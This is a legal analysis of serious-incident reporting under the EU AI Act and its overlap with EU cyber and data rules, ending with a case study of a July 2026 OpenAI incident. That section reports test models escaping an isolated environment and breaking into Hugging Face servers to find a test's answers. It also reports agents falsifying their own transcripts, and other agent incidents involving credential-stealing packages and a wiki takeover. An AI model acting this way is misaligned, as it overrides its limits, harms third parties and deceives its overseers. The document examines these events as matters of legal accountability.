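# Serious-incident reporting under the EU AI Act and its overlap with EU cyber rules

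## What Article 73 requires and how the draft guidance reads it

Serious-incident reporting laws require companies to tell a public authority when something they make or operate has caused grave harm. In the European Union, makers of medical devices have this duty, and power companies and banks must report serious failures of their computer systems. The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since 1 August 2024, adds a reporting duty for AI. An AI system usually runs inside some other business, so a single failure can fall under two or three of these laws, each with its own deadline and its own authority to notify.

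The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes the Act's four levels of risk for AI systems, from banned practices such as social scoring down to systems that pose little or no risk. The reporting duty in Article 73 concerns the second level, high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use falls in an area listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, recruitment or the supply of electricity. It can also be high-risk because it forms part of a product, such as a lift, a toy or a surgical robot, that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate.

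The provider is the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it in its work. A software firm that sells a CV-screening tool is a provider, and the employer that screens applicants with it is a deployer; a bank that builds its own credit-scoring model is both. Providers carry the main duty to report. Their reports go to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on the market, in the country where the incident occurred. (Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty, and report to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission.)

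Under Article 3(49), an event is a serious incident when an AI system's malfunction, or some other incident involving it, results directly or indirectly in at least one of four harms:

- (a) a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- (b) a disruption of critical infrastructure, in its running or its management, that is both serious and irreversible;
- (c) a breach of EU rules meant to protect fundamental rights;
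- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

A near miss, in which a system fails and nobody suffers for it, is outside the definition.

Much of this wording is open to interpretation, and Article 73(7) gave the European Commission until 2 August 2025 to explain it. The Commission published a draft, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, on 26 September 2025. The draft is unfinished, with several lists ending in bracketed dots and only a single line of notes on the Commission's own role.

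### One report from start to finish

One of the Commission's examples is a CV-screening tool that rejects applicants because of their gender. An employer using this tool is a deployer, so when it notices the problem, Article 26(5) requires it to immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the employer takes on the provider's duties.

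*Article 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets two time limits for the provider. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the serious incident, even if it is still investigating. In the example, the latest date is 16 March if the employer passed the news on at once. Some incidents have shorter limits.

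| Step | Who acts | Time limit | Where the limit comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform the provider and the authorities | Deployer | 24 hours | Draft guidance on Article 26(5) |
| Report a serious incident in general | Provider | 15 days | Article 73(2) |
| Report a death | Provider | 10 days | Article 73(4) |
| Report a widespread infringement, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Provider | 2 days | Article 73(3) |
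| Reply to the authority during the investigation | Provider | 24 hours | Draft guidance on Article 73(6) |
| Take measures | Market surveillance authority | 7 days from receiving the report | Article 73(8) |
| Notify the Commission | National authority | Immediately | Article 73(11) |

The statute counts the days from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. It does not explain when the deployer's awareness counts, and the Commission's summary of the deadlines mentions only the provider. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe, a lobby group for banks, asked in its *Consultation Response Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) why deployers should have only 24 hours when providers have 15 days. One answer is that the provider's deadline may already be running before the deployer reports. In a two-day case, a deployer that took its full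 24 hours would then use up half the provider's time.

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across borders. In one variant, the same operator causes the same kind of harm in at least three member states at once. The CV tool could easily qualify if employers in several countries use it, and the provider would then have two days to report. The European Commission would apply Article 73(3) only to widespread infringements that are also serious incidents, although the article's literal wording covers them either way.

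Article 73(5) lets the provider send an incomplete first report and complete it later, because two days is little time to find out what went wrong. The Commission says a provider should send an initial report even if it cannot yet tell whether a disruption to infrastructure is irreversible.

Providers report on the European Commission's form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025). It opens with the receiving authority's name and reference number, followed by the dates when the provider submits the report, when the incident began and ended, when someone detected it, and when the "manufacturer" became aware that it was reportable. (The AI Act uses "provider"; "manufacturer" looks like a leftover from medical-device forms.) The provider also ticks whether the report is initial, follow-up, final, or combined initial and final. According to the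 European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*, the remaining four sections cover the AI system, the incident, the provider's analysis and any further comments. AFME wanted additions to these sections, including a field for the reference number of a parallel data-protection report and a secure way to attach logs and model versions.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission reads this broadly, listing software updates, hardware replacements and configuration changes to the components involved, overwriting training data and editing log files as factors pointing to an alteration. AFME objected that incident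 response consists largely of such steps, and proposed covering only changes that "may significantly affect" an investigation. The objection has some force, because the statute refers to investigations and the Commission has extended that to any change. But the provider only has to inform the authorities, not wait for their permission, so a short message before the patch goes out would seem to satisfy the rule.

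The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures under the EU's market surveillance regulation, which can include ordering a product off the market. If the report concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that enforce them, such as equality authorities. It reports every serious incident to the Commission, whether or not it has acted on the incident itself.

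### The Commission's tests

A provider's duty to report depends first on causation. The European Commission applies a but-for test, under which a malfunction caused the harm if the harm, in its concrete form, would not have occurred without it. A probable causal link is enough, and it may run through a human decision. For example, a bank may refuse a loan because a credit-scoring system wrongly marked the applicant as unreliable, or a doctor may choose the wrong treatment because an imaging system misread a scan. If the imaging system is itself a medical device, however, Article 73(10) limits its provider's reporting duty to rights infringements, and medical-device law covers the patient's injury. Harm from wrong and unexpected use does not count, but harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse does.

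AFME found the combination of "likely" and "indirect" causation confusing without quantitative criteria. Such criteria would probably not help, because the provider has to judge what a doctor or loan officer would have done with a correct output, which depends on how far they relied on the system.

The Commission draws on medical-device guidance to interpret serious harm to health. Such harm includes life-threatening injury, hospitalisation or an extended hospital stay, and psychological illness that keeps a person from significant activities of daily life.

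With critical infrastructure, a disruption must be both serious and irreversible, and the second word does nearly all the work. The Commission's examples of a serious disruption include a threat to life and the destruction of key infrastructure, but also mere "disruption in social and economic activities", which almost any power cut would meet. The signs of irreversibility are far more demanding:

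- someone has to rebuild physical infrastructure, or replace specialised equipment that is not readily available;
- essential records, such as patient data or civil registries, are gone and nobody can reliably reconstruct them;
- a critical node, such as a rail junction or a power substation, is out of action and a replacement would take years;
- water, soil or air is contaminated.

By this test, a faulty control system that blacks out a city for a day but leaves the equipment intact has not caused a serious incident under point (b). The same fault would count under point (b) if it destroyed a substation. A death during the blackout would make the event a serious incident under point (a).

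Under the draft guidance, property damage is serious if it leaves the property unfit for its intended purpose. The cost of repair is not decisive, but it "should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price". If an AI system damages a machine that cost €200,000, the repair must therefore cost more than €10,000 for the incident to be reportable as property damage. Even a €15,000 repair would not be enough by itself, because the machine may still work. The Commission also lists cultural value, effects on livelihoods, permanence and knock-on damage as factors, without explaining how they weigh against the 5% minimum. For environmental damage, it mostly refers to existing directives, which consider the damage's extent, duration and reversibility.

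### Must a rights infringement be "serious"?

Unlike points (a), (b) and (d) of the definition, point (c) does not contain the word "serious". On its face, it covers any infringement of EU law protecting fundamental rights that an AI system led to. The European Commission would count only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" (the Charter is the EU's bill of rights). Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of particular ethnic backgrounds.

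The Commission gives two reasons. Article 73 covers only serious incidents, so point (c) needs to be read narrowly. Without a filter, authorities would also receive many reports that require no action from them.

The practical reason is good. EU discrimination and data-protection law is broad, and the provider of a hiring tool with thousands of customers might otherwise have to report every unlawful rejection. The textual reason is weaker. "Serious incident" is a defined term and point (c) is part of its definition, so the term itself can hardly add a condition that the legislature wrote into the other three points but left out of this one. Even if point (c) does need some threshold of gravity, that threshold need not depend on scale. If a biometric system misidentifies one man and he spends a month in jail as a result, the interference with his rights is grave but not large-scale, and a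 filter against trivial reports would not need to exclude it.

The scale test is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's stated wish for an early warning system, since a pattern of discrimination first appears as a handful of individual cases. The draft is inconsistent too, because its passage on causation uses the example of a single person who was refused a loan.

AFME also complained that some passages require large scale while others seem to include single incidents, and it asked for objective criteria modelled on the 5% figure. Its question about whether the test applies to deployers may be more important, because an employer sees only its own applicants. If it finds five wrongful rejections and decides that five is not large scale, it will not alert the provider, which is the only company able to discover that the same thing has happened to thousands.

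Law firms shared the banks' concerns about the wording. DLA Piper (2025) reported broad industry criticism of undefined or vague terms throughout the definition, and Taylor Wessing (2025) called the rights category one of the most innovative yet challenging parts of the duty. The Commission also seems not to have decided which infringements should count. Its questionnaire asked respondents for examples of infringements that interfere with rights on a large scale and of infringements that do not. Respondents who disagreed with the Commission's own examples had 500 characters to explain why. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group, published a longer version of its answers because of the character limit, which *AIAL's comments for Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions Draft Guidance* (Pandit, 2025) describes as extremely short. The consultation closed on 7 November 2025.

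Guidance cannot amend the Act, and the Court of Justice would make the final ruling on what the Act means. A provider that relies on the Commission's reading and does not report a minor but clear infringement therefore does so at its own risk. The reading matters most where another EU law already requires an equivalent report, because Article 73 then requires providers to report only rights infringements.

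### The position in December 2026

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the AI Act's timetable. The law firm Cooley says it was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. It moves Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, and the amending law does not change its date, although the law is usually summarised as postponing the high-risk rules.

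In practice, Article 73 has almost nothing to apply to. It binds providers of high-risk systems, but the rule that classes systems as high-risk, Article 6, is in Section 1 of Chapter III, which is among the postponed provisions. Article 111(2), as amended, leaves little room to argue that the list in Annex III is enough on its own. It exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the Chapter III date of 2 December 2027, which includes every Annex III system on sale today. The exemption covers the whole Act except the banned practices, and ends if a system's design changes significantly after that date. The deployer's duty to report serious incidents is itself postponed, because Article 26 is in Section 3.

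The exemption will continue after the postponement ends. It depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market, and later units of the same design are treated the same way. A CV-screening tool launched in November 2027 and never significantly redesigned could stay outside Article 73 for as long as private employers use it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

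The final guidance is also late. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, had expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission released drafts of the guidance and the template in September 2025 on its *AI Act* (2025) consultation page, and no final version appears to have followed. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) listed developments including a new draft template for a different duty, the fundamental-rights impact assessment, but no guidance on Article 73.

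The law has changed in at least two ways since the draft guidance. In the draft, the European Commission listed machinery among the products subject to Article 73, but the European Parliament and Council have since removed it and told the Commission to add equivalent requirements to machinery law by August 2028. They have also changed who receives some reports. A company that develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it will usually report to the AI Office, which passes the information to the authority in the provider's home country. The exceptions are critical infrastructure and certain systems of financial institutions, whose providers still report to national authorities.

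## Which law gets the report when AI fails in a power grid or a bank

Electricity companies report serious computer failures under NIS2, a directive on cybersecurity in critical sectors, and banks do so under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Manufacturers of hardware and software also have reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, as do organisations that handle personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Many of these reports go to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), and some also go to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

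| Law | Who reports | Trigger | To whom | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, Article 23 | Operators in critical sectors | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption of the service, large financial loss or considerable damage to others | CSIRT or another national cyber authority | Early warning 24 hours after awareness; notification 72 hours after awareness; final report one month after the notification |
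| DORA, Article 19 | Financial firms | A major incident in their information technology | Financial supervisor | First notice 4 hours after the firm classes the incident as major, and normally no later than 24 hours after awareness; intermediate report 72 hours after the first notice; final report one month after the intermediate report |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers of digital products | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | CSIRT and ENISA | Early warning 24 hours after awareness; notification 72 hours after awareness; final report 14 days after a fix is available (vulnerability) or one month after the notification (incident) |
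| GDPR, Article 33 | The organisation that decides how and why to use the data | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk | Data protection authority | 72 hours after awareness, where feasible |

For banks, DORA reporting replaces NIS2 reporting. A supplementing regulation, 2025/301, sets DORA's time limits. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) also requires operators that a government has designated as critical to report significant disruptions within 24 hours, whether the cause is a computer failure or a flood.

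The reporting duty in the Cyber Resilience Act has applied since 11 September 2026, although most of that Act applies only from December 2027. The duty covers products already on the market, whereas the AI Act exempts most older systems. If attackers exploit a flaw in grid-control software sold in 2025, the manufacturer must therefore report the flaw now, but Article 73 of the AI Act may never apply to that software.

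### The equivalence rule

Article 73(9) of the AI Act is meant to spare companies from reporting the same event twice. It covers Annex III systems from "providers that are subject to Union legislative instruments laying down reporting obligations equivalent" to those in the AI Act (text as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). Under the AI Act, these providers have to report only infringements of fundamental rights, which is point (c) of the definition of a serious incident. For deaths, irreversible disruptions of infrastructure and serious damage to property or the environment, a report under the other law is enough.

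In its draft guidance, the European Commission treats NIS2, CER and DORA as equivalent. It has postponed addressing how Article 73 relates to the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act.

### Three versions of a grid failure

Suppose an electricity network operator has built an AI system that balances the load on its lines and disconnects customers when supply runs short. The operator is both the system's provider and its deployer, and the system is high-risk because it is a safety component in the supply of electricity. It went into service in January 2028, after the postponed high-risk rules began to apply. Something goes wrong at 08:00 on 7 March 2028, and the operator notices immediately.

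In the mildest version, the system misreads a sensor and blacks out a city until the afternoon. The operator must send the CSIRT an early warning by 08:00 on 8 March, a notification by 08:00 on 10 March, and a final report a month later. It does not have to report the blackout under the AI Act, because the disruption is not irreversible. Even if a patient on a home ventilator died during the blackout, no AI Act report would be due, because a death falls under point (a) and the equivalence rule removes the duty to report incidents under that point.

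If the system instead overloads a transformer until it burns and permanently disables the substation, the NIS2 dates stay the same, but the disruption is now a serious incident under point (b). NIS2 reports are enough because of the equivalence rule, without which the operator would also have to report the incident to the market surveillance authority by 9 March.

In the third version, one of the European Commission's examples, a load-shedding system uses a proxy for household income to decide whom to disconnect, and so systematically cuts off poor areas. The network works as designed, so this is probably not a NIS2 incident, which must compromise data or services. But the operator must report a rights infringement under the AI Act, whatever other laws require it to report. If its analysts discover the pattern on 7 March, it must report by 22 March.

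The Commission does not name the legal obligation that this system breaches. EU equality directives prohibit discrimination on grounds such as race and sex, but not income, so a provider would have to rely on the Charter's broader list of grounds or on the non-discrimination rules in electricity law. The obligation is easier to identify in another of the Commission's examples, where a system ranks water-pipe repairs using a variable correlated with ethnicity and so delays safe water for disadvantaged groups.

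### When an outside vendor supplied the system

The draft guidance is unclear about whether the loss of a substation must be reported under the AI Act. In paragraphs 17 and 18, the European Commission says that a severe disruption reported under NIS2 is also a serious incident under the AI Act if an AI system caused it and it is irreversible. But in paragraph 60, it says that because the infrastructure sectors in Annex III are subject to NIS2, the AI Act requires only rights infringements to be reported in those sectors.

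These passages are compatible for an operator that built its own system. The loss of the substation is a serious incident, but the operator need not report it under the AI Act. That label then has little effect, because the provider's duty to investigate and the authority's seven-day deadline to act both depend on a report.

Paragraph 18, however, is about a vendor that learns its customer has reported a disruption under NIS2. A vendor that only sells software usually has no NIS2 duty of its own. Telling this vendor that the disruption is a serious incident serves little purpose unless the vendor must report it, but under paragraph 60 it would not have to, because the failure occurred in the electricity sector.

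The AI Act supports paragraph 18, because its equivalence rule depends on which laws the provider is subject to, and a vendor outside NIS2 does not meet that condition. The sector-based reading may come from paragraph 56, where the Commission paraphrases the rule as applying to high-risk systems subject to equivalent laws and leaves out the word "providers". That reading would also leave little use for the two-day deadline for infrastructure disruptions, since the systems most likely to cause them are in the sectors it would exempt.

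One practical reason to look at the sector is that the operator has already reported the substation fire to the state, so a vendor's report about the same fire looks like the duplication the rule was supposed to prevent. But the vendor knows which other utilities run the same software, and the operator may not. The market surveillance authority can also order a product off the market, which a CSIRT cannot.

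If the statute's wording prevails, the case of the lost substation changes as follows when the operator bought its system:

- The operator sends its NIS2 reports as before. By 8 March it also informs the vendor and the market surveillance authority, as Article 26(5) requires of deployers.
- The vendor reports to the market surveillance authority by 9 March if its two days run from the operator's awareness, or by 10 March if they run from its own and it heard only on 8 March.

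If someone died during the short blackout, the vendor would also have to report the death within ten days. The vendor would report the discriminatory load-shedding instead of the operator, even under paragraph 60.

Article 26(5) contains no equivalence rule, so a deployer seems to be required to notify the authority even if the Commission is right that the vendor has no duty to report. The Commission does not address this point.

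Testing whether the provider's other reporting duty covers the incident in question is more sensible than a purely literal test of the provider's status. A large vendor may be subject to NIS2 because it also runs a cloud service, but that duty concerns its cloud, not a customer's substation. The Cyber Resilience Act, which applies to many software vendors, requires reports of exploited vulnerabilities and security incidents, but control software can destroy a transformer without involving either.

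This test would also narrow the exemption for operators that build their own systems. Suppose such an operator's AI system switches a power line back on while a technician is working on it, killing the technician without interrupting anyone's supply. NIS2 probably does not require a report, because the service was never compromised. If the operator is exempt merely because it is subject to NIS2, the AI Act does not require one either, and the authorities would learn of the death only through other rules, such as those on workplace safety.

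### A bank's credit model

Suppose a bank has built its own credit-scoring model, also put into service in January 2028. On 7 March the model crashes at 08:00, and the bank cannot process loan applications for the rest of the day. Whether this is a major incident under DORA depends on criteria such as the number of clients affected and the length of the outage. If the bank classes it as major at noon, its first notice is due by 16:00 that day. If it sends the notice at 16:00, the intermediate report is due by 16:00 on 10 March and the final report a month after that. The AI Act requires no report, because a delayed loan is not one of the four harms.

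A failure that produces wrong scores is harder to classify. If a faulty update marks thousands of solvent applicants as unreliable, the bank may have infringed the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. The GDPR protects a fundamental right, so the bank might have to report under point (c) even though the model did not discriminate against anyone.

The equivalence rule will seldom matter for credit models, which rarely kill people or damage property. Lost records could be an exception, because the European Commission lists financial transactions among the essential records whose permanent loss points to an irreversible disruption. If a model corrupted a bank's records beyond recovery, the bank could rely on the equivalence rule and report only under DORA. An outside vendor could not, because DORA's reporting duty binds financial firms, not their software suppliers. The draft is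 also confusing here, because it applies the exemption insofar as AI systems "are considered financial entities", and software cannot be a financial entity.

In another of the Commission's examples, a bank's model uses applicants' postcodes and systematically rejects people from predominantly minority neighbourhoods. No system has crashed and no data has leaked, so neither DORA nor Article 33 of the GDPR requires a report, but the AI Act does. If the bank built the model and discovers the pattern on 7 March, it must report by 22 March. If it bought the model, it must inform the vendor and the authority by 8 March, and the vendor then makes the full report. The same rules apply to an insurer's tool that infers genetic predispositions from pharmacy purchases and raises some customers' premiums without their consent.

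### Do other authorities pass reports on?

The equivalence rule does not require the authority that receives the other report to forward it to the market surveillance authority. NIS2 requires cyber authorities to cooperate with a list of other bodies, including data protection authorities and financial supervisors, but not the AI Act's authorities. A CSIRT may pass on a report that mentions an AI system, but it may also record the loss of the substation as an equipment failure, particularly if the operator did not yet know the cause when it wrote the first notice.

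The AI authority's best source may therefore be the deployer's message under Article 26(5). When the operator built the system itself, it has no separate vendor to inform, and under the Commission's reading the AI authority would receive no report. Article 73(11) does not fill this gap, because it requires national authorities to notify the Commission only of incidents they know about.

Banks are in a better position. Under Article 74(6) of the AI Act, the market surveillance authority for AI that a bank uses in its financial services is normally its financial supervisor, which also receives DORA reports. The report then at least reaches the right organisation, though perhaps not the staff who deal with AI. (Member states may choose a different authority in some circumstances.)

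A country can achieve something similar for electricity by giving one regulator both jobs. Luxembourg appears to have done so, judging by its comments in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026). Luxembourg also has a reporting platform, SERIMA, that can serve several regulators and laws. It plans to use SERIMA for NIS2, CER and GDPR reports, but does not list AI Act reports among the platform's uses.

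Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, found that NIS2 and the AI Act overlap especially strongly in incident reporting. They recommended joint guidance and coordinated enforcement as a first step. In the case of the lost substation, it would help even to give CSIRTs a short instruction to ask whether an AI system was involved and, if so, to forward the report.

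### The single entry point

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports as part of its Digital Omnibus, a separate bill from the one that postponed the high-risk rules. A company would submit its information once, on a platform run by ENISA, which would send it to every authority entitled to it. ENISA would have 18 months from the law's entry into force to develop the platform, according to a Council of the EU document. The law firm Kennedys explains in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that the proposal would change how companies submit NIS2 reports but not their duty to notify.

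The Digital Omnibus's single submission for incident reports does not appear to cover the AI Act. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* lists NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, CER and eIDAS (the EU law on electronic identification), with electricity and aviation rules to follow. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* adds the Cyber Resilience Act. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's trade association, asked in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) for the AI Act to be covered too, along with a common template and better-aligned deadlines. Unless the AI Act is added, an operator with a bought-in system could report the lost substation under NIS2 and CER in one submission, but would still have to contact the AI authority separately.

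France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden jointly opposed a central platform in the Council of the EU's *Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026), arguing that it would only make incident response more complex. Member states also warned of risks to national security and to the security of information systems, according to the Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026). Cyprus, which was chairing the Council's negotiations, proposed that each country set up its own entry point and that ENISA provide only an information page.

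The Cypriot draft of June 2026 gave governments considerable freedom. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), national entry points would have certain core tasks and could take on others, and ENISA would develop open-source software that countries could choose to use. Under these terms, a government could probably accept AI Act reports through its entry point but would not have to. The draft would also have limited GDPR notifications to breaches likely to result in a high risk and extended the deadline from 72 to 96 hours.

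The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and kept the national model. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), the Council wants a national entry point in every member state, an EU-level information point, and provisions for more harmonised and cross-border notification. A company with incidents in five countries might still have to use five entry points, at least until governments connect them.

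The Council and the European Parliament cannot begin negotiations until the Parliament adopts a position. Its internal talks are on hold because the EPP, the largest political group, is divided, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a December 2026 article by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. EU leaders had called for agreement on all pending omnibus packages by the end of 2026, but this one will almost certainly miss that deadline.

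## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and the duty on model developers

Article 73 covers high-risk systems, many of which run on general-purpose models that other companies developed. Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act places a separate duty on providers of the most capable models, which it calls general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations belongs in this category. These providers must track serious incidents, document them and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 expressly excludes this duty. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the postponement of the high-risk rules did not affect it.

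### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

The Act does not say how long an "undue" delay is. The deadlines come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers may sign as a way to demonstrate compliance. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, Commitment 9 in the Code's Safety and Security chapter sets limits of two, ten or 15 days for the harms in the Act's definition, the same as Article 73. The Code also sets a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, a category missing from the Act's definition. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

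The first report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model and the evidence that it was involved, the developer's response, and its recommendations to the authorities. If some of this information is missing, the developer must record the gap. The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report adds a root cause analysis and any related patterns found in the developer's monitoring, such as earlier near misses. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

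The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). Unlike the Article 73 form, the template has no clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final, which act legal found surprising given the staged deadlines.

### The July 2026 intrusion

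Hugging Face runs a public platform for AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The test ran with reduced safeguards in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models left that environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the main intrusion to an internal research model, which it calls Internal Model 1 (IM1). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released to the public, played a smaller part. Its agents, copies of the model working autonomously, reproduced one of the attacks and copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that altogether the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging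 Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 11 July | Agents first run code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, having detected and contained the intrusion, discloses it publicly |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert flags suspicious agent activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face |
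| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its models' involvement |
| 25 July | The Code's five-day limit ends, counted from 20 July |
| 2 August | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers |

OpenAI also disclosed the events to the AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). The disclosure date does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI met the five-day limit.

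### Was it a serious incident?

Article 55 relies on the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49), which the legislature wrote for AI systems and did not adapt when it added rules for models. The reference to systems is a small obstacle to applying the definition here, because a model that runs as an agent with tools is arguably a system too. The list of harms is a bigger obstacle. Nobody died, and Bastians and Herbosch note that Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law. They add that "property" seems to mean physical objects, which fits the Commission's comparison of repair costs with the purchase price. On that reading, copying code and data would not count as property damage.

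They also see no sufficiently serious infringement of fundamental rights in the public record. This conclusion is less certain, because OpenAI says the agents obtained "limited private data". If any of that was personal data, copying it may have infringed the GDPR, and the text of point (c) does not require an infringement to be serious. But the Commission's large-scale test would probably exclude such an infringement.

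On the wording alone, OpenAI probably did not have to report. Bastians and Herbosch argue that it did, based on the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models. Paragraph 103 counts as serious incidents "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", with "(self-)exfiltration of model parameters and cyberattacks" as examples. A model that exfiltrates itself is the attacker, so they argue that breaches "related to the model" include attacks by it. The test in the Code is similarly whether the model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to a breach. They defend this broad reading by the purpose of the reporting duty, since the AI Office needs to know about systemic risks that materialise, and the Court of Justice considers a provision's purpose and context as well as its wording.

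Part of the incident might qualify even if only attacks on the developer count, because the agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters between 13 and 19 July. But that cluster supported virtual machines and may not have held the models. A report about it would also not necessarily have covered Hugging Face.

The purposive argument makes sense as policy, but its legal basis is uncertain. None of the four listed harms is a cyberattack, and EU law generally requires a clear legal basis for penalties. A developer that had not signed the Code could therefore argue that the Commission may not fine it for failing to report something that only the guidelines mention. This argument is weaker for OpenAI because it signed the Code and so undertook to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission has said it will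 focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow it.

Neither document defines a "serious" breach. Bastians and Herbosch point out that about 700 agents joined the attack in this one and that some agents falsified their own transcripts. This breach would probably meet any sensible threshold.

### Does the Act cover a model under test?

Article 2 limits the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers argue the research exemption puts testing outside the Act.

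This argument is strong for IM1. OpenAI (2026) first called it a "pre-release model", then said on 28 July that it was an internal prototype "never intended for public release". The difference matters because, according to Bastians and Herbosch, some authors think the Act's duties already apply during development if the developer plans to release the model in the EU. Even on that reading, the duties would not apply to a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

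The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so IM1 would come back within the Act's scope if the escape from the laboratory to Hugging Face's servers counted as such testing. The escape does not qualify, because the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, carried out to gather data.

The second way is more promising because the Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. If IM1 and GPT-5.6 Sol share a pre-training run, IM1 might count as a version of a model already on the market. OpenAI describes IM1 as "comparable in scale" to Sol, which doesn't establish whether they share a run.

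The argument for the exemption is much weaker for Sol. OpenAI released it two days before the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, so its testing was no longer taking place before its market launch, assuming the release included the EU. Sol's reduced safeguards do not change this. As Bastians and Herbosch point out, the Act requires adversarial testing of these models, and it would be strange if Article 55 required such tests but did not cover the incidents they cause.

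They conclude that Sol brought the incident within the Act, and that OpenAI then had to describe IM1's role too, because a report without the main attacker would hardly contain the "relevant information". The second conclusion is convincing, but the first has a problem with causation. Sol's agents reproduced an existing exploit, and the main intrusion would probably have happened without them. Under the but-for test in the draft guidance on Article 73, Sol would have caused only the publication of the private evaluation data. OpenAI's duty would then depend on whether that publication was a serious breach by itself. The Code's phrase "directly or indirectly" is broader, but it still requires that Sol's involvement led to the breach.

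OpenAI therefore had good reason to report as a signatory of the Code, but a duty to report under the Act alone is arguable at best. If OpenAI had tested only IM1, even the argument based on Sol would not have applied.

### Reports on other incidents

OpenAI's handling of other incidents follows no obvious rule. In May 2026, its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. By mid-October, OpenAI had not said whether it had reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

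But OpenAI did report another incident from May, in which thousands of its agents allegedly took control of a German wiki. The Commission confirmed receiving the report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. It is unclear which obligation OpenAI was meeting. OpenAI therefore reported the takeover of a wiki but not an incident that included attempted credential theft, even though the latter seems more serious.

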